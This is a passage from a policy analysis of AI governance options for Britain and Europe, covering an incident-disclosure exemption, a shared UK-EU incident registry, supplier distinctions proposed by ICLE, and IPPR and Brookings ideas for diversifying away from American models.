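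An exemption for disclosures to allied safety institutes and regulators could solve both problems, but no one seems to have published a proposal for one. *Looking ahead* comes closest by proposing that Britain and the EU build a common registry of AI incidents, with matching definitions, and monitor the most sensitive cases separately. The registry would need staff, secure systems and a legal basis for each side to contribute, while an exemption would need only a change of wording, though officials would have to decide which countries count as allies.

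ICLE, an American think tank, wants CADA to make the same distinction between suppliers, based on whether a provider's home state is likely to use it as a weapon against Europe and whether the provider could resist. The Commission would have to make a political judgement about each country and revise it as relations change. This would be awkward from the start, because the United States was formally an ally when it cut off Europeans in June.

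IPPR would rather make the American answer matter less. It recommends that Britain manage its dependence on American models by working with other middle powers with substantial capabilities of their own to contribute, until together they become indispensable. Brookings (2026) suggests a more modest version for procurement, diversifying suppliers and writing interoperability and portability into standards and contracts so that a buyer can move its work between models. A ministry would have to pay to keep a second product tested and ready, but it could then switch off a model after a foreign warning, or cope with a foreign order, without buying everything at home.
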